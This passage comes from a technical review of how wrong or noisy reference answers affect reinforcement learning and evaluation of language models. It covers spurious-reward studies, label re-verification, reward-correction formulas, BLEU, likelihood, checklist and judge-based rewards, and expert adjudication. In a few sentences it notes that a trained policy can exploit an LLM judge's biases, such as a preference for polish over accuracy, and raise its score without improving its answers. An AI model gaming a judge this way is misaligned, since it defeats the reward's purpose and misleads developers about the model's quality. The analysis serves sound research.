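Three papers from 2025 suggested that RLVR can cope with very noisy rewards. The first, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), sampled 64 answers to each training question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It kept only the questions whose most common answer did not match the key, and trained the model to give that answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points with the correct labels and 21.4 with random rewards.

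The second, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, by Lv and colleagues, reversed the rewards for every answer to some questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. The third, by Park and colleagues, examined how clipping affects training, and later authors cite it as evidence that clipping can offset some of the harm from noisy labels.

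The papers that reported these results also reported exceptions. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct labels clearly did better than the other rewards, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score the other rewards changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although the average J was still 0.4.

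### The re-verified labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the labels that Shao and colleagues had treated as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, and used software and GPT-5 to compare the labels with the lists. They removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 problems.

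If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the clean-up missed some correct labels. Zhu and Kang found no errors in their final check of 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, which makes chance more plausible. Either way, at least one in six of the model's supposed mistakes was a correct answer that the original grading had rejected.

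They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the labels that remained. It scored lower than the same model trained on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition. Rewarding every answer in the required format, right or wrong, worked at least as well as training on the remaining labels.

During training, the model received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because the wrong labels were its own most common mistakes and were easy to match. Its answers also became shorter. When it had several attempts at each question, the share of questions it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training.

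The average loss across the benchmarks fell from 9.8 points with 100% wrong labels to 1.5 points with 10%. "Destructive" therefore describes a key that is entirely wrong better than one with 10% wrong labels, even though the wrong labels matched the model's own errors.

Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. Accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This suggests that labels the model rarely produces can harm training as well as waste data. One possible reason is that an answer that occasionally matches the label by luck in a group of 16 gets an advantage of up to 3.87, however bad its reasoning.

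Zhu and Kang's text-to-SQL experiment is closer to what developers face, because human annotators made the errors. The researchers took 600 random items from BIRD's training set and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set when trained on the original version. The five included Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so the result is not limited to Qwen, which 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used.

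An error rate of 62% is unusually high, so a key with fewer errors should do less harm. Some of the difference may also come from clearer questions, as with the corrections to BIRD's development set.

### Replies and other explanations

None of the three earlier groups appears to have published a direct reply to Zhu and Kang's critique, which appeared in March 2026. Shao and colleagues had revised *Spurious Rewards* shortly before, on 25 February, and the new abstract no longer gives the result for incorrect labels. The paper's ICML 2026 summary still states that incorrect rewards can appear to improve mathematics scores. It attributes such gains to habits the model already had, such as working through problems in Python-like code, and not to new reasoning skills, so on that reading the paper never argued for training on wrong labels.

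On single attempts at MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's model did about as well after training on wrong labels as before, whereas Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 24.1 points. Removing some correct labels would not easily explain a difference this large. The starting score may account for some of it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to prompt formatting, which can shift the score before training.

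Another explanation for gains from wrong labels is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for the model's own wrong majority answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A higher MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that wrong labels teach Qwen models mathematics.

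*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can tolerate verifier errors, this time in programming tasks. The best average test reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 as the rates of false positives and false negatives both rose from 5% to 30%. These are peak scores, so they would not reveal a later decline, and most settings were run only once.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sides studied different kinds of noise. Random errors may cause a correct answer to be rejected in one rollout and accepted in the next, so their effects partly cancel out. A wrong key rejects the correct answer every time, and if the key contains one of the model's common mistakes, it also rewards that mistake consistently.

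This probably explains most of the conflict, but Lv and colleagues' experiment fits less well. On a question with reversed rewards, J is −1, as in the example with eight rollouts, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved with 40% of the questions reversed. One difference is that reversing the rewards reinforces every wrong answer, so it doesn't teach any particular misconception, while a wrong key reinforces only one. The damage from a real key should therefore depend on how many errors it contains and how many of those the policy would make itself.

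### Correcting for the average error rate

If a developer knows how often a grader is wrong, it might seem possible to correct the rewards without finding the individual errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, so that J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

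(r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of correct answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0. A perfect grader would give the same averages. However, dividing by a small J magnifies random variation.

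The forward correction avoids the division and needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while wrong answers average −0.7. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for correct ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader.

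Both corrections have to replace GRPO's advantages instead of changing the rewards beforehand. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In the example with eight rollouts, the advantages would still be +2.65 and −0.38.

To estimate ρ₁, Cai, Wang and colleagues have a small language model re-examine a random sample of the answers that a rule-based grader rejected. Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. If the small model re-examines 40 of the rejected answers and accepts 10 of them, an estimated quarter of the 400 rejections, or 100, were wrong. The estimate of ρ₁ is then 100/(600 + 100), or about 14%.

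The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with each kind of reward:

| Model | Rule only | Language model only | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

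The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. These experiments address graders that reject correct answers because of their form, such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3. An appeals model that also sees the key will probably overturn few verdicts based on a wrong key, since language models given a false reference often reject correct answers too.

### Why an average cannot identify the wrong keys

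Even a perfect estimate of the average error rate would not fix the wrong answers in the key. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong and the forward correction uses ρ₁ = 0.1. In the example with eight rollouts, the mistaken answer gets a weight of +0.1 and each of the seven correct answers gets −0.9, so the update still favours the mistake. On a question whose reference answer is correct, the same weights favour the right answer. The correction depends only on the grader's verdict, which does not show whether the reference answer is correct.

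The backward correction would work if it used separate error rates for each question. On the question with the wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts the only wrong one, so both rates are 1. The formula becomes (r − 1)/(−1) = 1 − r, which correctly reverses the rewards. But someone who knew these rates would already know the key was wrong and could correct it. Cai, Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1. They also assume the error rates are the same for every question and answer, and acknowledge that some bias remains when the rates vary.

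In one test of uneven error rates, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. The forward correction raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 17.6% to 31.9%. But the grader was better than chance on both groups of formats, with a J of 0.75 for the first and 0.35 for the second, whereas J is zero or negative when the key is wrong.

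This may be why the forward correction did not help in Zhu and Kang's experiments. They gave it the true share of wrong labels, but in mathematics, with half of the labels wrong, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO. On the uncorrected BIRD data, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data, and one model did significantly worse with the forward correction than without it.

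The average doesn't show whether the rollouts agree with each other. If seven of eight give the same answer and the key rejects it, the key may be wrong. However, the same pattern appears when the key is right and the model confidently repeats a mistake. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that a model trained on its own majority answers improved at first, then got worse as it increasingly reinforced its mistakes. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, re-verifying the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references.

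## Rewards for resembling or beating a reference text

A developer can use an expert's summary or short story to reward a policy, even though such texts have no final answer to match against a key. The reward can measure how closely the policy's answer resembles the expert's text, how many items it satisfies on a checklist drawn from that text, or whether a judge prefers it to that text. The choice matters most when the policy's answer is better than the expert's, because a reward for resemblance penalises the improvement, a checklist usually gives no credit for it, and a judge may reward it.

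### Word overlap

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how much of an answer's wording also appears in the reference. Let pₙ be the share of the answer's runs of n consecutive words that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

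Take the bridge closure again. The expert's summary is "The bridge will close for repairs in May". Three possible answers from a policy would score as follows:

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close for repairs in May | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The bridge will close for repairs in June | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.84 |
| The bridge will close for repairs from 3 to 9 May | 7/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.48 |

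The false answer scores much higher than the one with the exact dates. If seven rollouts copied the expert and one gave the exact dates, GRPO would give that one an advantage of −2.65, the same as for a wrong answer among seven right ones. The size of the gap in reward doesn't change this advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

BLEU nevertheless works well as a reward for weak models. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first compared it with people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. With five model-written references for each prompt, people preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. They preferred the reply that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher in 76.7% of cases, and the longer reply in 65.1%. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. A reply with both headings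 and the reference's figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other reply scored 0.10. Neither was close to the reference, but the one that followed the instruction shared more of its wording.

Agreement depends on which model writes the reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a tiny model, probably weaker than most of the models that wrote the replies, so the Qwen test is the closest the experiment comes to scoring answers that are better than their reference.

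Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They took 50,000 prompts with reference answers, about 45% of them written by people, and trained on the 5,000 prompts for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks with an LLM judge:

| Model | Before | Imitation | BLEU reward | Reward model | Developer's own chat version |
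|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

For the Qwen models, using BLEU as the reward worked better than imitating the same references and nearly as well as using the reward model. Random rewards raised the 7B model only to 35.3, so not just any reward would produce BLEU's gain. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers blind and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

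None of the three models was close to writing better answers than its references, so moving towards the references usually meant improving. For a stronger model, the choice of training prompts would add to the problem. Chang and colleagues treat a low BLEU score as a sign that a prompt is hard, but a strong model would also score low where its answers improved on the reference, so training would concentrate on those prompts.

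Extra references can help because BLEU gives credit for any run of words that appears in at least one of them. If one of five experts had given the bridge's exact dates, the dated summary would have lost little. An improvement that none of the experts thought of would still lower the score.

### The probability of the expert's text

Another way to reward likeness uses only the policy's reasoning and discards its answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reasons about a question x, producing a reasoning text z. The training program then puts the reference answer y* where the policy's answer would have gone, and calculates how likely the policy was to write it:

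R = π(y* | x, z)

Here π denotes the probabilities the policy assigns. If the policy has a 70% chance of writing the reference "102" after a piece of reasoning, the reward is 0.7. Sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words). On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate language model checked the answers during training. Smaller models did about equally well with either method. Scores improved slightly when the team accepted several equivalent forms of each correct answer in mathematics, so accepting only one wording can lower scores even when answers are short.

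A reward equal to the probability of the reference text is close to zero when the text is long. If the policy gives each token of a 300-token reference a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole text is 0.8³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 0.81, but the reward would still be practically zero. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this, since it would rise from −67 to −63.

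*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards: the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, and the logarithm of that probability. Both worked on mathematics problems with short answers. On long proofs and instructions, models trained with the plain probability learned almost nothing, while those trained with the logarithm did about as well as models trained by ordinary imitation. The models trained with the logarithm also stopped reasoning at any length before long answers, so the method had largely turned into imitation.

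Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, got more from a similar reward. Their policy reads a summary of a novel so far, together with notes on the characters and a synopsis of the next chapter, and writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A second model, which stays fixed, writes the chapter from the plan. The reward measures how much the plan helps the second model predict the chapter the novelist wrote:

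I = 100 × (1 − PPL(y* | x, plan) / PPL(y* | x))

PPL is perplexity, e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means better prediction. If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement I is 2% and the plan gets the full reward of 1. Smaller improvements get 0.9 or 0.5, and anything under 0.05% gets a reward of 0.

People who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. From their choices, Gurung and Lapata estimate that a reader would prefer a chapter based on the trained policy's plan to one based on an untrained policy's plan 64.7% of the time, and to one written without a plan 76.5% of the time. Each estimate comes from only about 20 comparisons. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the novelist's chapter to a model's, so here too the policy was well below its reference.

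Suppose a policy plans a better chapter than the novelist wrote. In the published book, a detective finds a letter by chance, but in the policy's plan she works out where it is from clues in earlier chapters. The plan earns nothing because it makes the published chapter harder to predict. No one reads the chapter the plan would have produced, so its quality cannot affect the reward.

The earlier two-answer example, in which experts gave the superior answer only 5% of the time, shows where these rewards lead. If p is the share of standard answers from the policy, its average reward under VeriFree is

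0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1, so the superior answer disappears. The logarithm gives 0.95 ln p + 0.05 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.95. The policy then ends up giving the superior answer as rarely as the experts do.

### Checklists drawn from the reference

A checklist separates the content of the expert's text from its style. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each question and its reference answer and write a list of criteria, about seven or eight on average. An LLM judge checks the policy's answer against each item. The reward is the weight of the items the answer satisfies divided by the total weight, much as in HealthBench. Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In a second version, the judge sees the whole list and gives the answer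 one score from 1 to 10.

The policy can now vary its wording, order and length. For the bridge closure, the list might have one item each for mentioning the closure, the repairs and the month of May. The dated summary satisfies all three and isn't penalized for its extra words, but the expert's vaguer sentence also gets full marks. If every rollout satisfies the list, the advantages are all zero, so the reward doesn't train the policy to keep the dates. Adding a fourth item of equal weight for exact dates would give the vague summary 3/4 and the dated one 4/4.

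The model that writes the checklist sometimes adds such items itself. One question in the paper's science dataset is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference is a single sentence giving ethanol as the answer. The checklist also includes an explanation based on polarity, a discussion of solubility constants and an example involving emulsifiers, all of which the question mentions or implies. By my reading of the seven items, the reference satisfies only two, with weights of 1 and 0.9 out of a total of 5.3, so it would score 36% on the checklist written from it, which a policy could easily beat.

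A checklist can also turn an expert's choice into a requirement. A medical question in the same paper asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an essential item requires that amount. If the reference were wrong, an answer that gave a better dose and met every other requirement would lose 1/5.3, or 19%, of the reward.

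To compare rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with the reference | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from the reference | 35.9% |
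| Checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |

The same reference was more useful as the source of a checklist than as a text to compare answers with, and much more useful than as a text to imitate. However, HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, which probably favours the checklist methods. On a separate multiple-choice science test, checklists had only a small advantage over direct comparison with the reference.

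In another comparison, training on all the items did better than training on only the essential ones (37.2% against 34.9%). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, describes items that go beyond an answer key by penalising unsound steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is right.

As the policy improves, it will still eventually satisfy every item on a fixed list. Gunjal and colleagues suggest changing the weights during training, with correctness first and style later, but reweighting can't reward a merit that is missing from the list. That requires adding items. In Evolm, a 2026 method cited by *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the criteria evolve together with the language model. Any such method needs a person or a model that can recognise a new merit in the policy's answers and distinguish it from a new way to raise the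 judge's score without improving the answer.

### Rewarding a win over the reference

The most direct way to reward improvement is to ask a judge which text is better. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) give the policy a reward of 1 if an LLM judge prefers its text to the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Unlike the critic trained by Cai and colleagues, which is rewarded for finding the expert's answer, this judge is not rewarded for identifying who wrote which text.

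The judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, always saw the policy's text second, which made winning harder because LLM judges tend to favour the first text. Judging each pair in one order instead of both also halved the cost.

All the references came from language models, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works with human texts. For each prompt, Lei and colleagues collected answers from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, plus one from the policy before training. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned to imitate long-form writing, against different fixed sets:

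| References | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus's answers | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers | 86.15 |
| The best answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

In this experiment, references that were too strong did far more harm than weak ones. The strongest references made the model worse, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the model winning too rarely early in training. They also report that when the references were the model's own earlier answers, it soon beat them almost every time and then stopped improving, but its final score was only 0.18 points below the result with Qwen-Plus's answers.

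Both problems have the same cause. GRPO learns from a prompt only if the rollouts get different rewards. If the policy wins with probability p, and we ignore ties, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group get the same result is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Win rate | Groups with eight identical results |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

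At a 98% win rate, about 85% of groups consist entirely of wins and provide no training signal. At a 50% win rate, fewer than 1% of groups are all wins or all losses. These percentages don't apply exactly to Lei and colleagues' work, which mainly used PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of a group average. But PPO also changes the policy very little after a win if the predicted reward was already close to the reward for winning.

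When the policy's win rate is high, the remaining training signal may be mostly noise. Suppose the policy's text is always better, but the judge wrongly picks the reference 2% of the time. Every loss is then the judge's mistake, but a single loss among seven wins still gets a large negative advantage.

Lei and colleagues rank the references for each prompt from worst to best and start with the worst, so that the policy is compared with text near its own level. When the policy beats one reference, the next comparison on that prompt uses a stronger one. Average scores on three writing benchmarks were 82.17 before reinforcement learning, 83.41 with references in no particular order, 83.83 with two preset levels of difficulty, and 84.49 with the adaptive schedule. The benefit of adapting to each prompt is uncertain, because the last two scores differ by only 0.66 and had standard deviations of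 0.54 and 0.37 between evaluation runs. The gain over the starting model is clearer. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 84.04 to 87.29, while further training to imitate high-quality references left it at 84.07.

The schedule can only postpone saturation. Once the policy regularly beats the best reference for a prompt, there is no stronger reference to replace it with. A developer with one human text per prompt reaches that point after the first promotion.

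### Which rewards let the policy pass the reference

For the bridge summaries, the rewards compare as follows, assuming a checklist with three equal items and a judge who knows the dates of the closure:

| Policy's answer | BLEU | Checklist from the reference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Wrong month | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Exact dates | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1 |

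Only the judge's preference gives the dated summary a higher reward than the expert's. A policy trained to resemble the reference can improve until its answers are about as good as the reference, but after that the reward pushes it back toward the reference. A policy trained on a checklist can surpass the reference only if the checklist includes criteria that the reference doesn't meet, so the result depends on who adds those criteria.

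Writing-RL gives some evidence that a policy rewarded for beating reference texts can outperform the models that wrote them. The trained Llama model averaged 87.29, above GPT-4o's 85.60, although it had started only 1.56 points behind. The paper gives no benchmark scores for Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote references. All the scores came from LLM judges, though not the same judge as in training. Human annotators compared texts on 100 prompts and preferred the trained models' texts to those of the best imitation-trained models more often than not.

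A policy trained on a judge's preferences will also learn any biases in them. Lei and colleagues report agreement of 0.75 between their judge and people. If part of the remaining disagreement comes from a consistent preference for polish over accuracy, the policy could still exploit that preference with better references, because the judge would apply it to them too.

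## Correcting the reference, or supervising without one

Developers who doubt their references can have experts correct them, compare the model with something else, or train and test the model without human answers. This section covers these remedies from most to least reliant on people, starting with expert corrections of an existing answer key and ending with training on labels that the model wrote itself. Most of them still need trustworthy human judgment, even if it is no longer in the answer key.

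### Letting experts settle disputed labels

Adjudication starts with an existing key and a model that disagrees with parts of it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used it on a benchmark in which a system reads a sentence and picks the right meaning of one word from a list in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Another team had already corrected the 4,917 items in 2022. The new review had three steps:

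1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item. If at least six of them disputed the label, the item went to review. This produced 363 items.
2. Three professional lexicographers each chose a meaning or replied that none could be chosen. They did not see the existing label, the models' answers or one another's choices.
3. The team applied a rule it had fixed in advance. A meaning chosen by at least two lexicographers became the label. If two or more could not answer, or all three chose differently, the team removed the item.

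The lexicographers changed 211 labels and confirmed 96, and the team removed the other 56 items. One changed label was for "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". The old label defined it as an investigation, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of a written report.

Philippov and colleagues then scored the same answers from each system against three versions of the labels. ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained on labelled word meanings.

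| System | Original labels | Labels of 2022 | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

With the original labels, SANDWiCH beat both language models. With the new ones it trails them by about 10 points.

The lexicographers could change only labels that GPT-5.5 had disputed, which might favour GPT-5.5. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been selected, gained 3.3 points from the final correction, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. Bias towards GPT-5.5 therefore explains little of the gain.

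Mistakes that models share with the old labels are a bigger problem. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all gave "negotiation" in "negotiation text" the same meaning as the old label, but all three lexicographers rejected that meaning. As in discrepant analysis, the experts never see a wrong label when the models' answers match it.

The lexicographers did not review the other 4,554 items. To estimate how many of those labels are wrong, Philippov and colleagues used five frontier model families that had not taken part in the selection. All five disputed the label on 16 items (0.35%), and at least four did on 51 (1.1%). This estimate also misses shared mistakes, so they propose having lexicographers review a random sample of the items that the models had not flagged.

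Suppose the lexicographers reviewed 300 such items and changed 6 labels. This would suggest that about 2% of the unreviewed labels, or 91, are wrong. Correcting them could move a score by nearly 2 points, and the three best models are 0.7 points apart. Even if the lexicographers changed none of the 300, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or about 45 labels, at 95% confidence.

Philippov and colleagues also propose repeating part of the review with a different screen. The screen they used highlighted the meanings that earlier annotators or automatic systems had considered plausible. The instructions told reviewers not to treat a highlight as a hint, but nobody measured whether the highlights influenced them.

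A fixed rule also produces a label when experts disagree. All three lexicographers chose the same meaning for only 35.5% of the 363 items. This rose to 63.1% when the team merged closely related meanings, so many of the disagreements were over distinctions that professionals do not draw consistently. A two-to-one vote on such an item is weak evidence that a model was wrong.

### When the expert cannot follow the model's answer

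A lexicographer can read a sentence and see why a model chose a meaning, but on harder tasks the experts may be unable to tell that the model is right. The two-out-of-three rule gives the model credit only if at least two experts recognise its answer as correct. If three Go professionals had voted on AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar moves, they might have rejected some that won games.

Suppose a model disputes 100 entries in the answer key of a mathematics benchmark and is right about 80 of them, but experts reviewing the disputes can confirm only 50. If the experts keep the old entry whenever they are unsure, 30 wrong entries stay in the key, and developers will trust them more because experts have rechecked them. If the experts instead remove the questions they are unsure about, the benchmark loses questions on which the model outperforms them.

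Keeping disputed questions and reporting a range would be more accurate. If a model gets 900 marks out of 1,000 and another 40 of its answers are unresolved, its score is between 90% and 94%. The width of the range shows how much the score depends on the unresolved answers.

Experts could also read the model's argument before they decide. They would confirm more correct answers, but they might also accept a wrong answer because its argument is persuasive. It is safer to ask the model for something the expert can check independently. For example, an expert who can't follow a 40-page argument that a formula is false can still put a number the model supplies into the formula and see it fail.

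### Changing the comparator

A developer who compares a model with an expert can make the comparison fairer without correcting the expert's answer. The simplest change is to let judges declare a tie, but the result then depends on how the developer counts ties. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30% is level with the expert. It would score 70% on GDPval's headline figure, which adds ties to wins, but 50% if each tie counted as half a win.

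Allowing ties also helps with preference pairs, because the developer can drop tied pairs instead of labelling the expert's answer as better. But judges must also be able to label the model's answer as better. Otherwise, allowing ties removes only the harmless pairs, and pairs in which the model's answer is better stay in the data with the expert's answer wrongly labelled as better.

If each task has several expert answers, a developer can report how many the model beats, which is more informative than a comparison with one person who may have been careless. This score also has a ceiling, because once a model beats every expert on nearly every task, a better model can hardly score higher. Adding more experts helps only if some of them are better than the original group.

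The remaining option is to replace the expert with a stronger model, as AlpacaEval does when it compares answers with GPT-4's. Every new model then faces a strong baseline, and nobody has to pay experts, but the win rate no longer shows how the model compares with people.

A developer might link comparisons to estimate how often a model would beat the expert. Suppose model A beats the expert in 60% of comparisons, B beats A in 60%, and C beats B in 60%. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply, so C should beat the expert with odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a win rate of 77%. This assumes that judges would use the same standard if they compared C with the expert directly, which nobody has done.

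The assumption can fail badly if judges have a consistent bias. Suppose they prefer longer answers, each new model writes longer ones, and this alone gives every model a 60% win rate against the one before. After ten such steps the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The chain would predict that the newest model beats the expert 98% of the time, even if its answers had become no more accurate or useful. Judges who compared its answers directly with the expert's and checked the content would reveal the error.

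Philippov and colleagues used human labels as this kind of anchor when they replaced references used for training. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a collection of 226,036 word-sense examples that researchers have long used to train specialised systems. Its labels differed from the originals on 21.3% of the examples. They then retrained an older system, ESCHER, changing only the labels. Its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.4% on a standard test with the original human labels, and from 79.3% to 84.8% on the version of the test corrected in 2022.

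People had labelled both tests before the experiment, so ESCHER could not have gained merely by copying GPT-5.5's peculiarities. If GPT-5.5 had also written the test labels, a higher score might have shown only that ESCHER had learned to imitate it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own test of judges that rate code. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39, so the reported agreement with "ground truth" is mostly agreement with that model.

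Human anchors are also hard to maintain. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts evaluate models on executive decision tasks, notes that the organisers gradually lose access to the original experts. A new group would give somewhat different scores, so adding newer models eventually means repeating the whole study. Developers can reduce this work by saving the original human answers and some older models' answers. New judges can then compare these with the new model's answers, and any change in the old answers' scores will show how the new judges differ from the original ones.

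### Checking outcomes

For some tasks, an answer has consequences that a developer can check without asking an expert which answer is better. A Go program wins or loses. A model's program runs faster than an engineer's or it doesn't. These checks place no limit on the model at the level of human skill. But someone has to design them, and that person's mistakes can have the same effect as errors in an answer key:

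| Task | What the check does | How a mistake can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Runs the program on chosen inputs | The expected output is wrong, or the tests demand something the task didn't mention |
| Proving a theorem formally | Verifies that every step follows from earlier ones | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
| Forecasting | Compares the forecast with what happened | The wording of the question, or the source that settles it, gives the wrong outcome |

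The expected output in a software test is a reference answer for one input. Suppose an engineer who believes 1900 was a leap year writes a test that expects a calendar program to accept 29 February 1900. The test will reject correct programs and pass any that make the same mistake. The engineer can avoid some of these errors by testing properties of the output instead. For example, a sorting program should return the original items in order. A test can check this without storing the right answer for any list, and it will accept a sorting method the engineer has never seen.

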